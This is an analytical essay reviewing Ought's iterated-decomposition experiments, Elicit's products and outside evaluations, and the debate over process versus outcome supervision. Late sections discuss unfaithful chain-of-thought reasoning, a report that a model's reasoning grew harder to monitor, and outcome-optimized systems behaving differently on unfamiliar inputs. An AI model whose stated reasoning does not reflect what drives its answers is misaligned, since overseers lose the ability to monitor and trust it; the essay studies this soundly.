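The demonstrations were other randomly chosen QASPER questions, with their supporting paragraphs and expert answers. The ranker added 17 points and the demonstrations another 14, a split similar to that on the medical subtasks.

The full gain of 31 points is very unlikely to be luck (Fisher's test, p below 0.0001). The evidence for the demonstrations alone is weaker. Reppert and colleagues write that the best program significantly outperformed the ranker without demonstrations, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.06. A paired test could give anything from 0.0001 to 0.14, depending on how often the two programs were right about the same questions, and Ought did not publish that overlap.

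The best program has the same two steps as the baseline, and the developers improved both without splitting either further. Pruning, the only extra step they tried here, reduced the number of correct answers by two. The QASPER results therefore show that the repairs to the two steps transferred to a new field, but not that splitting a task into more steps helps.

### Word overlap, people and trained models

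The F1 scores can be compared only loosely with Dasigi and colleagues' results. They trained a model, LED, on 2,593 of their questions. LED could read up to 16,000 tokens at once, enough for 99% of the papers, so it needed no selection step. They also estimated a human score by grading each person's answer against other people's answers to the same question.

| Source of the answers | F1 |
|---|---|
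| Elicit's baseline | 15% |
| LED, given only the question | 22.5% |
| Ought's best program | 32% |
| LED, given the whole paper | 33.6% |
| People, graded against one another | 60.9% |

The baseline scored lower than LED, a model that was not shown the paper but had learned what kind of answer to guess. Without the paper, LED scored about 66% on both yes-or-no and unanswerable questions, but only 6% on questions whose answer was an excerpt. If Ought left out the unanswerable questions, LED's comparable score without the paper would be roughly 17%, still slightly above the baseline.

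Ought's best program came close to LED's F1 score without LED's training on thousands of QASPER questions. Its answers were probably right more often than LED's, because F1 penalizes correct answers that are worded differently from the expert's. One QASPER question asks how many tags the ENE set includes, and the expert's answer is "200 fine-grained categories". A program that answered "ENE has 200 tags" would share only one word with the expert and get an F1 of 29%, while the wrong answer "100 fine-grained categories" would get 67%.

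Even people who had read the same paper scored only 60.9% against one another. Dasigi and colleagues call this a lower bound on human performance, partly because the people answering were practitioners, not expert researchers. Ought was right to prefer grading by meaning, but it published no human score on that measure. The closest figure is from Dasigi and colleagues, who checked 273 of their own reference answers and judged 76% correct. So some of the reference answers Ought used to grade its programs were probably wrong. Nearly every question with several reference answers had at least one good one, but more than half of the questions in QASPER have only one reference answer.

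Demonstrations may also have raised F1 by teaching the model to write like the experts. The ratio of F1 to accuracy was a little under 40% with the baseline and with the ranker alone, and 46% with demonstrations.

The errors in the two studies have a common cause, which is failure to find the relevant paragraphs. Dasigi and colleagues examined 55 of LED's worst answers and found that in about a third LED had wrongly called the question unanswerable. When they gave LED the marked paragraphs instead of the whole paper, its F1 rose to 45%. Ought had seen the same effect on adherence when it used an oracle. Reppert and colleagues could have used QASPER's marked paragraphs to run an oracle test here too, or to measure the ranker's recall, but they report neither. They also publish no breakdown of the 31 questions that the best program got wrong.

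### The same ranking of programs

Reppert and colleagues say that the four programs finished in the same order as on the clinical trials, and take this as some evidence that the refinements are general. The claim about the order is slightly too strong, because pruning beat the ranker alone when the task was to name the experiments. The order does match for trial arms and adherence. On all four tasks, the ranker beat the baseline, and the ranker with demonstrations for answering beat the other three programs.

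The program with demonstrations came first, but that is only modest evidence that it is better, because it would have done so one time in three if the three refined programs had been equally good. Its margins are more persuasive, because demonstrations for answering added 8 to 15 points on each of the four tasks. No single difference is conclusive, but the same program would be unlikely to come out ahead every time by chance.

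QASPER also avoids several problems of the medical studies. Its papers are from another field, and Ought did not write the reference answers. As far as Reppert and colleagues report, the developers settled the design beforehand, including the ranker's cut-off, and did not revise it after seeing failures on QASPER. This makes the case study a replication, but only a partial one, because the same team ran the programs on the same model and graded the answers.

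### What could have inflated the results

Reppert and colleagues describe the baseline's failures before each repair. On both adherence and placebos, the errors they count come from the test set. For adherence, the 64 wrong answers match the baseline's score of 53% on 135 test cases. They may have done this analysis afterwards to explain the scores, but they also write that the developers started with selection because of the adherence diagnosis, which suggests that some test cases informed the design.

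The harm depends on what the developers learned from those cases. Learning that selection was the weak step would do little harm, since the development papers would surely have shown it too. Rewording prompts to suit particular test papers would be much more serious, especially for the placebo program, because its steps were so specific. The design of that program did come from development papers, though.

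Choosing a winner by its test score also tends to inflate the gains. The developers tried six refined programs on the trial tasks, and Reppert and colleagues highlight the gains of whichever scored best on the test set. If all six were equally good, the best score on 135 independent answers would typically be about 5 points above the average of the six, by luck alone. On adherence the winner finished 11 points above the average, so luck could explain part of the lead but probably not all of it. On QASPER, the program that the developers already favoured from the trials also scored best on the test set.

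The adherence answers are not independent, because arms of the same trial often share a sentence about dropouts, and a program that misses the sentence gets every arm wrong. Reppert and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to their p-value of 0.006, saying the true value is "somewhat higher". If each paper contributed three arms and answers within a paper had a correlation of 0.5, the 135 answers would be equivalent to about 68 independent ones, and the p-value would be about 0.05. A paired test would probably lower the p-value again, since both programs answered the same questions. Clustering should hardly matter on QASPER if Ought drew its 100 questions at random from the whole dataset, because only a few would have come from the same paper.

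Grading is harder to assess because Reppert and colleagues don't say who judged whether an answer matched the expert's, or whether that person knew which program had written it. A grader who expects the new program to be better may judge its answers more leniently, and answers about adherence leave a lot of room for judgment. On QASPER, F1 is a partial check on this because software computes it. F1 rose along with accuracy even for the ranker alone, which had no demonstrations from which to learn the experts' wording.

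The uncertainty about the number of cases matters most for naming experiments. The rise from 40% to 70% has a p-value of about 0.005 if there were 50 cases, as Reppert and colleagues state, but about 0.11 if there were 20, as the scores suggest.

The scores also can't show how much of the improvement came from iterated decomposition and how much from ordinary careful work. The case studies compare finished programs with a simple one that Elicit was already using, and no second team spent the same time on the same tasks without splitting them up or without traces.

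### The gains that hold up

The improvement on QASPER is the most trustworthy. A biased grader would have had to misjudge about 31 answers in 100 to create it, and it does not depend on a design fitted to the test cases. The improvement in placebo classification is also too large to dismiss because of these doubts, although simple keyword rules achieved nearly as much.

The best program was very probably better than the baseline on adherence and trial arms, but the published gains of 17 and 31 points are likely somewhat too high. The same is broadly true for describing placebos, where the total gain was eight answers. The differences between the minor variants are mostly too small to interpret. Two answers in 100 are not enough to conclude that pruning harms a program, nor are a few points on one subtask enough to conclude that adding context helps.

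The secure gains are all measured against a program that passes along a single paragraph. Ought did not test monoT5 with several paragraphs on QASPER either, so the ranker's own contribution is as uncertain there as it was on adherence.

Nobody appears to have published an independent reproduction of the three case studies. An exact reproduction is no longer possible because OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-002. QASPER is public, so another team could still run the two-step program on it with a different model, but Reppert and colleagues don't list the 100 questions they used.

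## How much human work each program took

Ought never published how long its procedure takes, which a team planning to copy it would need to know. Reppert and colleagues list the programs they tried with an accuracy score for each, but they don't report how many hours their developers spent, how many rounds of refinement they did, or how accuracy changed from one round to the next. Readers therefore can't plot accuracy against effort or tell whether most of the gain came in the first week.

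Ought's other publications don't report how much human work each program took either. When it announced ICE, Ought (2022) wrote only that its own staff had "found it useful in practice". The software's documentation gives no figure for time saved, and Ought reports no comparison of developers working with and without the viewer. The outline for the recording of the September 2022 lab meeting, which runs for an hour and 13 minutes, sets aside nine minutes for the placebo questions and five and a half for accuracy and baselines, but has no item on development time. The nearest thing to a figure for pace is Reppert and colleagues' expectation that programmers would in future improve a program with "many iterations per day", which suggests that in 2022 they managed fewer.

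Calendar dates don't help much in estimating the work either. Stuhlmüller could already show the placebo program alongside its baselines on 16 September 2022, but Reppert and colleagues don't say when he began, and the same small team was also building Elicit.

### Who did what

According to the paper's credits, Stuhlmüller ran the placebo study alone, and Reppert and George ran the other two together. Ben Rachbach chose and designed the tasks, Luke Stebbing built features of ICE, and Étienne Fortier-Dubois created most of the gold standards. Two more people worked on ICE at its beginning and end, and another helped to manage Reppert and Stebbing. Ought had ten people in August 2022, so a large part of the organization had some role in the three studies, though perhaps a small one.

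George was almost certainly Charlie, the machine-learning intern who answered a question in Ought's public session that month. He wrote that many of the lab's projects tested the limits of what models could do, so no ready-made solution would work. The work required someone who could program, write prompts and read clinical papers closely, but an intern's involvement suggests that it didn't require long experience of the method, which hardly anyone had at the time.

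### Writing and checking the answers

Some of the work can be counted, starting with the gold standards. For each answer, two contractors wrote drafts and an Ought worker wrote the final version, usually having to change the drafts substantially. The placebo test set had 61 trials and the adherence test set had 135 arms, so if Ought followed this procedure throughout, the two sets took 392 drafts and 196 final answers. Ought also needed answers for the questions about which trials and arms each paper contained, and for the development papers, but it didn't publish how many development papers there were.

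Paying two contractors to draft each answer did not remove the need for an expert. The drafts may have made the expert faster, since correcting a draft is usually easier than starting from nothing, and a disagreement between two drafts shows where to look. But contractors could not do the expert's work, which depended on a few trusted people, and mostly on one.

Grading adds work every time the developers change the program. Reppert and colleagues scored seven programs on adherence, comparing 945 answers with the gold standard, and four on the language-processing questions, which added another 400. They allow either a person or a language model to grade the answers and don't say which they used. Many adherence answers are short narratives, so a person would need perhaps a minute for each, or about 16 hours to grade all seven programs once. A developer who regrades by hand after each new prompt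 soon spends more time grading than writing prompts.

Someone then has to find out why answers were wrong. The published error analyses cover 119 failures: 64 adherence failures by the baseline, 40 by the best program, and 15 trials on which the baseline got the placebo wrong. People presumably did this analysis, since Reppert and colleagues hoped that language models would one day do it. For many of the 119, the people doing it also had to check what the selected paragraph contained. The developers must have read other, unpublished failures while they were designing the programs.

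Ought had sources of feedback for Elicit itself that took less work. Users could mark an answer with a thumb up or down, and contractors evaluated samples. A thumb down takes no work from the developers, but it doesn't identify the right answer or the step that failed. Many users ask about a paper because they haven't read it, so they may not notice that an answer is wrong.

### Work that carries over to the next question

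A team has to repeat all of this work for every new question, whichever method it uses to improve its program, because it can't measure improvement without correct answers. The other requirements vary by method.

| Kind of work | Who does it | What a new question needs |
|---|---|---|
| Program designed around one question (placebos) | A developer who has read many of the papers | Mostly a new program |
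| Keyword rules | A developer | New rules, if the question has reliable keywords at all |
| Prompt imitating a textbook | Someone skilled at prompts who also knows the subject | A new prompt |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A subject expert to label paragraphs, and a developer to train the model | New labels and another training run |
| Demonstrations | A subject expert | New examples, or none if existing ones from the same field will do |
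| Perplexity ranker | A developer, once | Nothing, since the cut-off stayed the same |

The placebo program took the most thought and produced the least reusable work. Stuhlmüller designed it after noticing how papers on trials describe their arms, an observation that would not help answer questions about funding or sample size. The one reusable part was the step that ranks paragraphs and answers from the best ones, which the program used both to list the trial arms and to describe the placebo.

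A single question can require a lot of writing. The textbook prompt, for example, contains 13 excerpts from four papers. For each paper, the author explained what every excerpt revealed about adherence, which was often nothing, and then wrote an example summary. The author also had to decide whether students whom researchers excluded after randomization count as an adherence problem, and concluded that they don't, strictly speaking, but that a careful reader should mention them. The prompt is more than 2,000 words long, and the model's context window held roughly 3,000, so the examples left little room for the paper that the program was supposed to read.

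Fine-tuning replaces that craft with labelling. Ought favoured methods that needed at most a few hours of an expert's time. This is the only limit on effort that Reppert and colleagues give in units of time, and they don't report how long the labelling took. Using weak classifiers to find candidate paragraphs helped keep the labelling short, but developers then had to run the classifiers, train the model and keep it in service.

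Writing demonstrations takes the least unusual skill, because answering a question about a paper and marking the supporting passages is close to what a reviewer already does. Ought built its demonstrations from the gold standards it needed for development, so they took very little extra work. Using only positive examples also saved labour, because reliable negative ones would require judging every other paragraph of the paper.

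Reppert and George wrote no new program for the language-processing questions. Dasigi and colleagues had already supplied the questions, the answers and the marked evidence, so Ought only had to prepare a sample, put new demonstrations in the prompt and grade the results. Accuracy rose by 14 points, even though the demonstrations were about different questions. In this case an expert's examples were useful across a whole field, which is important for a product whose users ask new questions.

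### When a shared program becomes cheaper

An illustrative model shows how these differences add up. The hours in it are invented, since Ought published none. Suppose that a team wants programs for N questions, and that each question needs G hours of work on gold standards and grading. The team can refine a separate program for each question, which takes H further hours every time. Or it can spend S hours on one shared program and then D hours per question on demonstrations. The totals are

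separate programs: N × (G + H)

shared program: S + N × (G + D)

The shared program takes fewer hours in total when N is greater than S / (H − D). The gold-standard hours (G, 30 in the table) cancel out because both plans need them. With H = 40, S = 120 and D = 4, the threshold is 120/36, or about 3.3, so the shared program takes less work for four or more questions.

| Questions | Separate programs (hours) | Shared program (hours) |
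|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 154 |
| 3 | 210 | 222 |
| 4 | 280 | 256 |
| 10 | 700 | 460 |
| 20 | 1,400 | 800 |

Elicit supported about twenty standard questions at the time. Even with that many, the shared program saves less than half of the hours, because most of the remaining work is gold standards. However many questions the team adds, the shared program still takes at least 34/70, or 49%, of the hours that separate programs would take. A team that already uses a shared program would save more time by speeding up the writing and grading of answers than by reducing the work on demonstrations.

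The result depends heavily on whether the shared program is good enough. Suppose that it fails on a fraction f of the questions, and that the team then has to refine a separate program for each of those after all. The threshold becomes

N > S / ((1 − f) × H − D)

If the shared program fails on half the questions, it saves time overall only from the eighth question on. If it fails on 90%, it never does, because the hours it saves on the other 10% only just make up for the hours the demonstrations take.

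Ought's results don't give a value for f. Ought built a separate program for only one task, and it never reported running the shared program with demonstrations on that task. It did try the perplexity ranker there without demonstrations, in a version that answered from a single paragraph. That version described only 2 of the 20 placebos correctly, while the separate program described 13. The comparison is unfair to the shared program, which did much better on other tasks once it had several paragraphs and demonstrations. It also doesn't show whether two or three hours with an expert would have been enough to match Stuhlmüller's design.

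The model doesn't include the cost of running the programs, and including it would strengthen the argument for sharing in Ought's case. For a paper with 40 paragraphs and a trial with two arms, the placebo program needed at least 157 language-model calls to decide whether there was a placebo. The shared program needs about 41 to answer any question, though some of its calls are longer. Separate programs could be cheaper to run if the developers replaced language-model calls with keyword rules, as they could have done for placebo classification.

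In a comment on Ought's April 2022 post, Ivan Vendrov made a similar argument about training. He thought systems built from separate parts could win because developers can reuse each part in many products. Someone building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or connect a general vision network to a general action network. The second design is likely to be much cheaper, since many other applications share the cost of training both networks. He added that training has to cost more than running the finished system for this to hold. For Ought's programs, the corresponding condition is that people's time costs more than model calls. That was presumably true for twenty questions about a few hundred papers, but it might not be true for millions of queries.

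### Spending the effort on outcomes instead

Vendrov also made the most direct objection to the whole approach. He thought it plausible that people should spend their limited time for supervising AI systems on specifying the desired outcome more precisely, rather than on "specifying and improving complex modular processes". He argued that processes may not become easier to understand as they grow. He could probably predict the behaviour and failures of a machine-learning system better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code, if he knew what outcome the system had been optimized for and in what environment. An attacker can find inputs that break either kind of system, but developers can probably generate such inputs automatically for the trained system and guard against them.

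By September 2025 nobody had answered this comment on Ought's post. In another comment, Vendrov had asked why the owners of a process-based system would resist optimizing it for results. David Schneider-Joseph replied that a system optimized only for results on its training cases may behave differently on unfamiliar ones, and that its owners would worry about this even if they cared nothing for wider risks. His reply also bears on the budget objection, because Vendrov assumes he knows the environment when he expresses confidence in his predictions. Knowing what a system was trained to do is less useful for predicting its behavior in an unfamiliar environment.

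There is some evidence that supervising steps takes more labour. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on the process with feedback on the outcome for training models on mathematical word problems. According to Reppert and colleagues' summary, process feedback made the reasoning steps more correct and easier to interpret, but required more labels. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says that feedback on every step has to come from people who understand every step.

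This work falls mainly on developers who train a model with feedback on each step. Ought's developers did less of it because they supervised outcomes, grading final answers and opening the traces mostly for the failures. The simple two-step program makes 51 model calls for a fifty-paragraph paper, and a developer might need to read only three or four of them to find the fault. Having separate steps also helped the developers see what to fix. Without them, Reppert and George would have known how many adherence answers the baseline got wrong, but not that the fault usually lay in choosing the paragraph, and they might have spent their time rewording the answering prompt.

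Ought's own results still support part of Vendrov's case. Demonstrations mostly specify outcomes, by showing the model what a finished answer should look like, and they were the kind of human work that transferred most easily. On the language-processing questions, examples of good answers were the only new human contribution to the program. But human work on the process also helped. The ranker, which improved a step in the process, took human work only once, at the beginning, and raised accuracy on those questions by 17 points with no work specific to the field.

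The placebo program better illustrates his worry about complexity. Even with every prompt in front of him, Stuhlmüller didn't foresee that the branch about trial arms would never produce a "yes". A program with ten such branches would have more hidden faults of this kind for someone to look for. Ought regarded at least some of these matters as open, and at the lab meeting it proposed research on how process-based systems hold up against adversarial inputs and how their performance scales compared with that of end-to-end systems.

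Vendrov's advice is hardest to follow where nobody can observe the outcome. In Ought's example of an AI adviser for business decisions, developers could train it on the returns from past trades, product launches and hires, or they could have people use AI tools to evaluate each proposed action thoroughly beforehand. A firm that makes thousands of trades a day can wait for the returns and should probably specify them carefully. When a decision's effects take twenty years to appear, the returns come too late to train on, so people have to supervise the reasoning, however much work that takes.

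## 2023–2026: split-up programs against stronger models

Ought (2023) announced on 25 September, within a year of publishing iterated decomposition, that it had spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company and moved most of its staff there, and they took their approach with them. Since then Elicit has had to compete with general-purpose models that can read a whole paper at once, which Ought's 2022 programs could not do.

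### What became of Elicit and ICE

Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt decided on the sale as an independent board with no conflicts of interest in the new company. They had advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. Their main reason was that Elicit could now raise money and grow. Ought received a share of the company in return, which the board considered prudent on financial grounds alone. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, but said it might resume its activities if Elicit returned profits to investors. Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding, led by the venture fund Fifty Years, and said more than 200,000 researchers used it each month.

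ICE did less well. A May 2025 record of Ought's code repository shows that it was last changed on 7 April 2025 and had 22 open issues. The documentation still described ICE as under active development, with a warning that any part of it might change or disappear. ICE supported only Python 3.9 to 3.11. In September 2026 Ought's home page still listed the 2022 announcement of ICE among its latest updates.

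### Elicit's pipeline in 2026

In 2022 Ought sketched how a careful person might decide whether to take iron supplements. They would clarify the question, search for papers, and check whether each one addressed the question, was a randomized trial, and had an acceptable risk of bias. They would then discard the papers that failed and summarize the rest. Elicit's product for systematic reviews, which launched in February 2025 according to the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki, works in much the same order.

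A year later Elicit adapted the product to PRISMA 2020, a guideline on what authors of systematic reviews should document, including their searches and their reasons for excluding papers. The company published these figures for each stage.

| Stage | What the software does | Elicit's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Runs keyword queries and a search by meaning, for up to 40,000 papers | One search by meaning finds 95% of the studies in the final review |
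| Screening of abstracts | Keeps or rejects each paper, with a reason and a quotation | Keeps 97% of relevant papers and rejects 93% of irrelevant ones |
| Screening of full texts | The same, with the whole paper | Keeps 99.5% and rejects 70% |
| Extraction | Answers questions about each paper, with a link to the passage, table or figure | 96% accuracy on methods, participants and interventions |
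| Report | Combines up to 200 papers | None |

The small losses at each stage add up. If the stages fail independently, the search and the two screenings together keep 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.995, or 92%, of the relevant studies. With 96% accuracy in extraction, about 88% of the relevant facts reach the table correctly. The keyword queries should raise the search's 95% somewhat. For comparison, Elicit reports that two human reviewers together keep 98% of relevant abstracts.

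Separate stages do make it easier to find out where the losses occur. In *How we evaluated Elicit Systematic Review*, Elicit tested an earlier version on papers from 58 published reviews, and it wrongly rejected 6.4% of the relevant ones. About half of these errors came from the step before screening, in which the software writes the criteria for including a paper. Ought's developers had diagnosed their programs in the same way in 2022. (The test was kinder to the software on irrelevant papers, because Elicit had first removed any that looked too relevant.)

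Elicit says it built the product on its long-held beliefs in process supervision and "factored verification", an automated check for hallucinations, which are statements in a summary that the source does not support. *Factored Verification* (2023) reports that the check was right 76.2% of the time on a standard benchmark, a record at that point. The researchers used it to estimate that the average summary of several academic papers contained 0.62 hallucinations if ChatGPT wrote it, 0.84 if GPT-4 did and 1.55 if Claude 2 did. These counts are rough, because the check is wrong about a quarter of the time. After the models corrected their own summaries in response to its criticisms, the summaries had fewer hallucinations on average, but not zero.

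### A whole paper in one prompt

Reppert and colleagues thought their programs' gains came mostly from helping the model use long texts. Current models can read a full paper at once, so much of the original reason for choosing paragraphs no longer applies.

Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent test of the two approaches in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*. They took 30 papers from three systematic reviews whose data two people had already extracted independently. In July 2024 they asked Elicit three questions about each paper, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the same questions in an ordinary chat with the PDF uploaded. The questions covered the participants, the study design and a result specific to the review. They had refined the prompts over four rounds on five sample papers.

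Elicit gave 83 complete or nearly complete answers out of 90, and GPT-4o gave 80. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 points in GPT-4o's favour to 12 points in Elicit's, so the study is too small to show that the two are equally good. On the hardest question, which was specific to each review, GPT-4o led by 24 answers to 23. Four of Elicit's answers and three of GPT-4o's contained invented or mislabelled data.

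This comparison of two products doesn't isolate the effect of splitting up the task. Elicit does not publish the technical details of its models, so nobody outside the company knows how many model calls go into one answer. Still, a user with a good prompt and a chat window did about as well as a user of a specialized product, which would have been impossible with the models of 2022.

An Australian team led by Scott Spillias found a clearer advantage for Elicit. The team compared Elicit with an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, called either once or several times, on questions about 33 papers on fisheries management. Elicit's answers were consistently better than both alternatives' answers, according to the passage that Elicit quotes. General models may have caught up between the two studies, but this is only a guess because the studies differ in subject, questions and grading.

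Models can still miss information when they receive a whole paper. In *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) tested models on extracting data from full papers for meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies. According to the 2025 preprint, the models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini, and the fields were hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. The extracted data were usually right, but all three models left out important information. Ought's baseline, by contrast, had missed information because its selection step passed on the wrong paragraph.

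Prompts tailored to the task raised recall by up to 15% in these tests, more than any other strategy Li and colleagues tried. Ought found something similar when it put demonstrations into its prompts. With a larger context window, developers can skip much of the work of selecting paragraphs, but they still have to show the model what they want to know, as Ought did with its demonstrations.

Macnamara (2026), commenting on a 2025 study by Jansen and colleagues, describes a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The language models in the study extracted data much faster than human meta-analysts, but their accuracy varied and was always lower, assuming that the humans were right. In one sample of articles, researchers took from less than one hour to more than six and a half hours to extract data from each article.

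### What outsiders found when they tested Elicit

Researchers outside the company have tested Elicit several times, and their figures vary widely.

Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, tested Elicit on randomized trials, which Ought's first two tasks also used. They had Elicit extract seven items from each of 20 trials that trained reviewers had already summarized for a Swiss nursing database. Half of Elicit's 140 answers were at least as complete as the reviewers'. Another 46% were partly right but lacked important information, and 4% were wrong or different.

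The results varied widely by item. Elicit's answer on study design was fuller than the reviewer's in all 20 trials. Its answers on interventions were among its worst, with 14 incomplete and 3 wrong or different. Bianchi and colleagues had asked Elicit to describe the control group's treatment in this item too, which would include any placebo, so it is the nearest equivalent to Ought's placebo descriptions. At the time Elicit could not read figures, so it could not use the flow diagrams in which many trials report dropouts. The company says the 2026 version can read figures.

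Bianchi and colleagues mostly used Elicit's ready-made questions. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues wrote their own questions and improved them using a procedure much like Ought's loop. For each of seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences, one researcher refined the prompts on eight papers, for up to five rounds per question, until Elicit got at least seven of the eight answers right. The researcher then ran the successful prompts on eight new papers.

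Of 90 questions, 30 passed in the first round, 28 in the second and 12 in the third or fourth. The other 20 never passed and took up 100 of the 231 rounds. Lagisz and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to the published reviews, which often defined their variables too vaguely for the definitions to be used as prompts. The team had to work out what the reviewers had meant, as Ought had to when it decided what counted as adherence.

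On the eight new papers, 48 of the 70 successful prompts (69%) again got at least seven answers right. Eight papers are too few to judge a prompt. Accuracy on them averaged about 87%, and if every prompt had exactly that accuracy, chance alone would leave about 71% of prompts with seven or more correct answers. The results therefore don't show that a third of the prompts were bad, although choosing prompts by their scores on so few papers must have inflated those scores.

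Elicit made several mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. It often took a statement that an ethics committee had approved a study as evidence that the researchers had registered a protocol, and it missed most funding statements. On 26 questions that two people had also answered independently, the people disagreed on 4 of 208 answers, while Elicit was wrong on 22. Elicit did find eight errors in the human data, less than 1% of the total. (The company gave the team free accounts but had no part in designing the study.)

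The table sets these results beside the figures that Elicit itself has published.

| Test | Answers | How graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit, 2025 | 128 | A language model compared them with vetted answers | 94% correct |
| VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm, as reported by Elicit | 1,511 | Against experts' extraction | 99.4% correct |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | 90 | Against published data that two people had extracted | 92% complete or nearly so |
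| Lagisz and colleagues | 536 | Against human data, checked by hand | 87% correct |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 140 | Against nursing researchers' summaries | 50% as full or fuller, 46% incomplete |

Elicit's 94% is the least reliable figure because the language model that graded the answers agrees with human graders 89% of the time, so its own errors are probably more common than the errors it was counting. Much of the difference among the other figures comes from what the graders required, since a summary of a treatment's effects can always leave something out, while a yes-or-no question has one right answer.

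In 2026 Elicit also cited a preprint of a randomized trial in which its hallucination rate, 1.0% over 5,100 items, matched that of experienced reviewers. The low rate is reassuring, but it doesn't include omissions, which the independent studies found far more often than invented data.

### An upgrade that made old prompts worse

On 16 May 2025, before Lagisz and colleagues had finished their analysis, Elicit made its "high accuracy" mode the default for all users. When the team reran its prompts on the same papers in June, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%.

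Lagisz and colleagues report a p-value of 0.053 for the difference, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. But their test treats the two runs as separate samples, although both cover the same questions. Between the runs, 60 answers changed from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. That calculation overstates the certainty, because one badly fitting prompt can make up to eight answers wrong. The counts also imply a fall of about 6 points, not the published 4.5, and Lagisz and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

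The most likely reason is that the team had fitted its prompts to the old version and didn't revise them for the new one. The team judged that the new mode sometimes inferred too much from a paper. For instance, when a methods section mentioned that two authors had screened the studies, Elicit now counted this as a statement of what each author had contributed. A few more rounds of refinement might have corrected this. Ought didn't have to adapt its prompts to a new model in its case studies, which used one model throughout.

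### Training on outcomes since 2022

In January 2023, Reppert and colleagues thought process supervision was ahead of outcome-based training because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one call. They expected outcome-based training to "crush" process supervision eventually unless somebody built the infrastructure to support process supervision on a large scale. They also thought better models would help process supervision by making the individual steps more reliable. A chain of four steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds 66% of the time, but if each step works 99% of the time, the chain succeeds 96% of the time.

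The early evidence on training was mixed. Uesato and colleagues had found that feedback on the process produced better reasoning steps but needed more labels. In 2022 Ought noted that DeepMind and OpenAI were better equipped for reinforcement learning on results, in which software rewards a model for good outcomes, than for collecting feedback on steps. Ought thought their researchers preferred outcome-based methods as a matter of taste, even where these worked worse.

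Outcome training did prevail for the strongest models, where the forecast mattered most. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the leading laboratories released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Developers train them largely by rewarding correct final answers to problems that software can check, such as those in mathematics and programming.

The amount of labeling required is a more plausible cause than a shortage of tools, which is what Reppert and colleagues' condition implies. One answer key can grade any number of attempts at a problem, but feedback on the process requires somebody to judge each step of each attempt. Software for recording a program's calls became common in these years, and outcome training advanced anyway.

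The victory was also less complete than "crush" suggests, because a developer can call an outcome-trained model at every step of a program and still inspect what passes between the steps. Such a program falls between the two extremes, where Ought had expected most systems to end up. It keeps the record that Ought wanted for users but gives up the safety argument about the parts, because each step relies on a model trained on outcomes.

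Elicit says that it still favours "compositional, transparent systems built out of bounded components" and hopes to show companies and model developers that such systems work. On 30 January 2025, it argued that reinforcement learning may improve language models today but cannot produce safe intelligence in the long term. Stuhlmüller and Byun still argued for process supervision on Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Radically Better Reasoning*, where they also discussed models of evidence and causes that a researcher could inspect.

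### Whether the steps explain the answer

The argument for explicit steps assumes that the record shows how the program reached its answer. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if the answer depends on it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, published by an Anthropic team in 2023, compared the faithfulness of ordinary chain of thought with that of two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered subquestions within a single text. In the other, separate calls answered the subquestions without seeing the rest.

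The team altered or cut short the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the reasoning had probably not mattered. Chain of thought gave the most accurate answers and the least faithful reasoning. Separate calls gave the most faithful reasoning and lost some accuracy, though they still did better than a model that answered with no reasoning at all. The single-text method fell in between. More faithful reasoning therefore came with lower accuracy, at least for the models of that year.

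The question has become more pressing now that models are trained on outcomes to reason at length. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

Separate calls don't guarantee faithfulness either. In Ought's placebo program, the branch that reasoned about trial arms was easy to follow but had almost no effect on the answers. A related difficulty with Elicit's product is that the supporting quotations and short explanation it shows beside each answer can vary more between runs than the answer does. When a second person in Lagisz and colleagues' team ran the same prompts on the same papers from another account, 89% of the answers matched, but only 200 of the 536 sets of quotations did (37%, although the abstract gives 46%), and only 29% of the explanations.

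A paper may state the same fact in several places, so two different quotations can both be good evidence. But if the quotation changes while the answer stays the same, it isn't a reliable record of what led to the answer. It still lets the reader check the answer against the paper. The 2025 upgrade clearly improved this, reducing the number of answers without a supporting quotation from 72 of 536 to 2.

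In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out that the risk of unsupported content is greater when a system generates text in several stages than when it does so once. They argue that checking the final output is necessary but not enough, and that developers also need to trace where the unsupported content probably entered. Splitting up the task is thus part of the reason developers need tools like ICE.

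### Why keep the steps?

The need to defend a result is now a better argument for explicit steps than accuracy. A review that informs a treatment guideline must list the excluded papers, the reasons for excluding them, and the source of each number. Elicit now sells its product mainly on this basis, and argues that general chat tools cannot meet the standard because they follow no fixed, documented procedure. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but a correct answer with no record of the search would not satisfy the PRISMA reporting guideline, however capable the model.

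Explicit steps can also help people decide when to trust a model. Reppert and colleagues cite experiments by Xie and colleagues (2022) in which people who could ask a model subquestions became better at judging when it was right. This help matters most for questions with no answer key, such as a forecast over decades. It is the strongest reason for process supervision but also the least tested, because all the tests of Elicit needed a set of correct answers.

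The main objection to split-up programs is that developers design the steps around a particular model's weaknesses. With a better model, some steps do nothing useful, and a few may hinder it by hiding text it could have used. Some of Ought's refinements have remained more useful than others.

| Refinement | Weakness it made up for | Still needed? |
|---|---|---|
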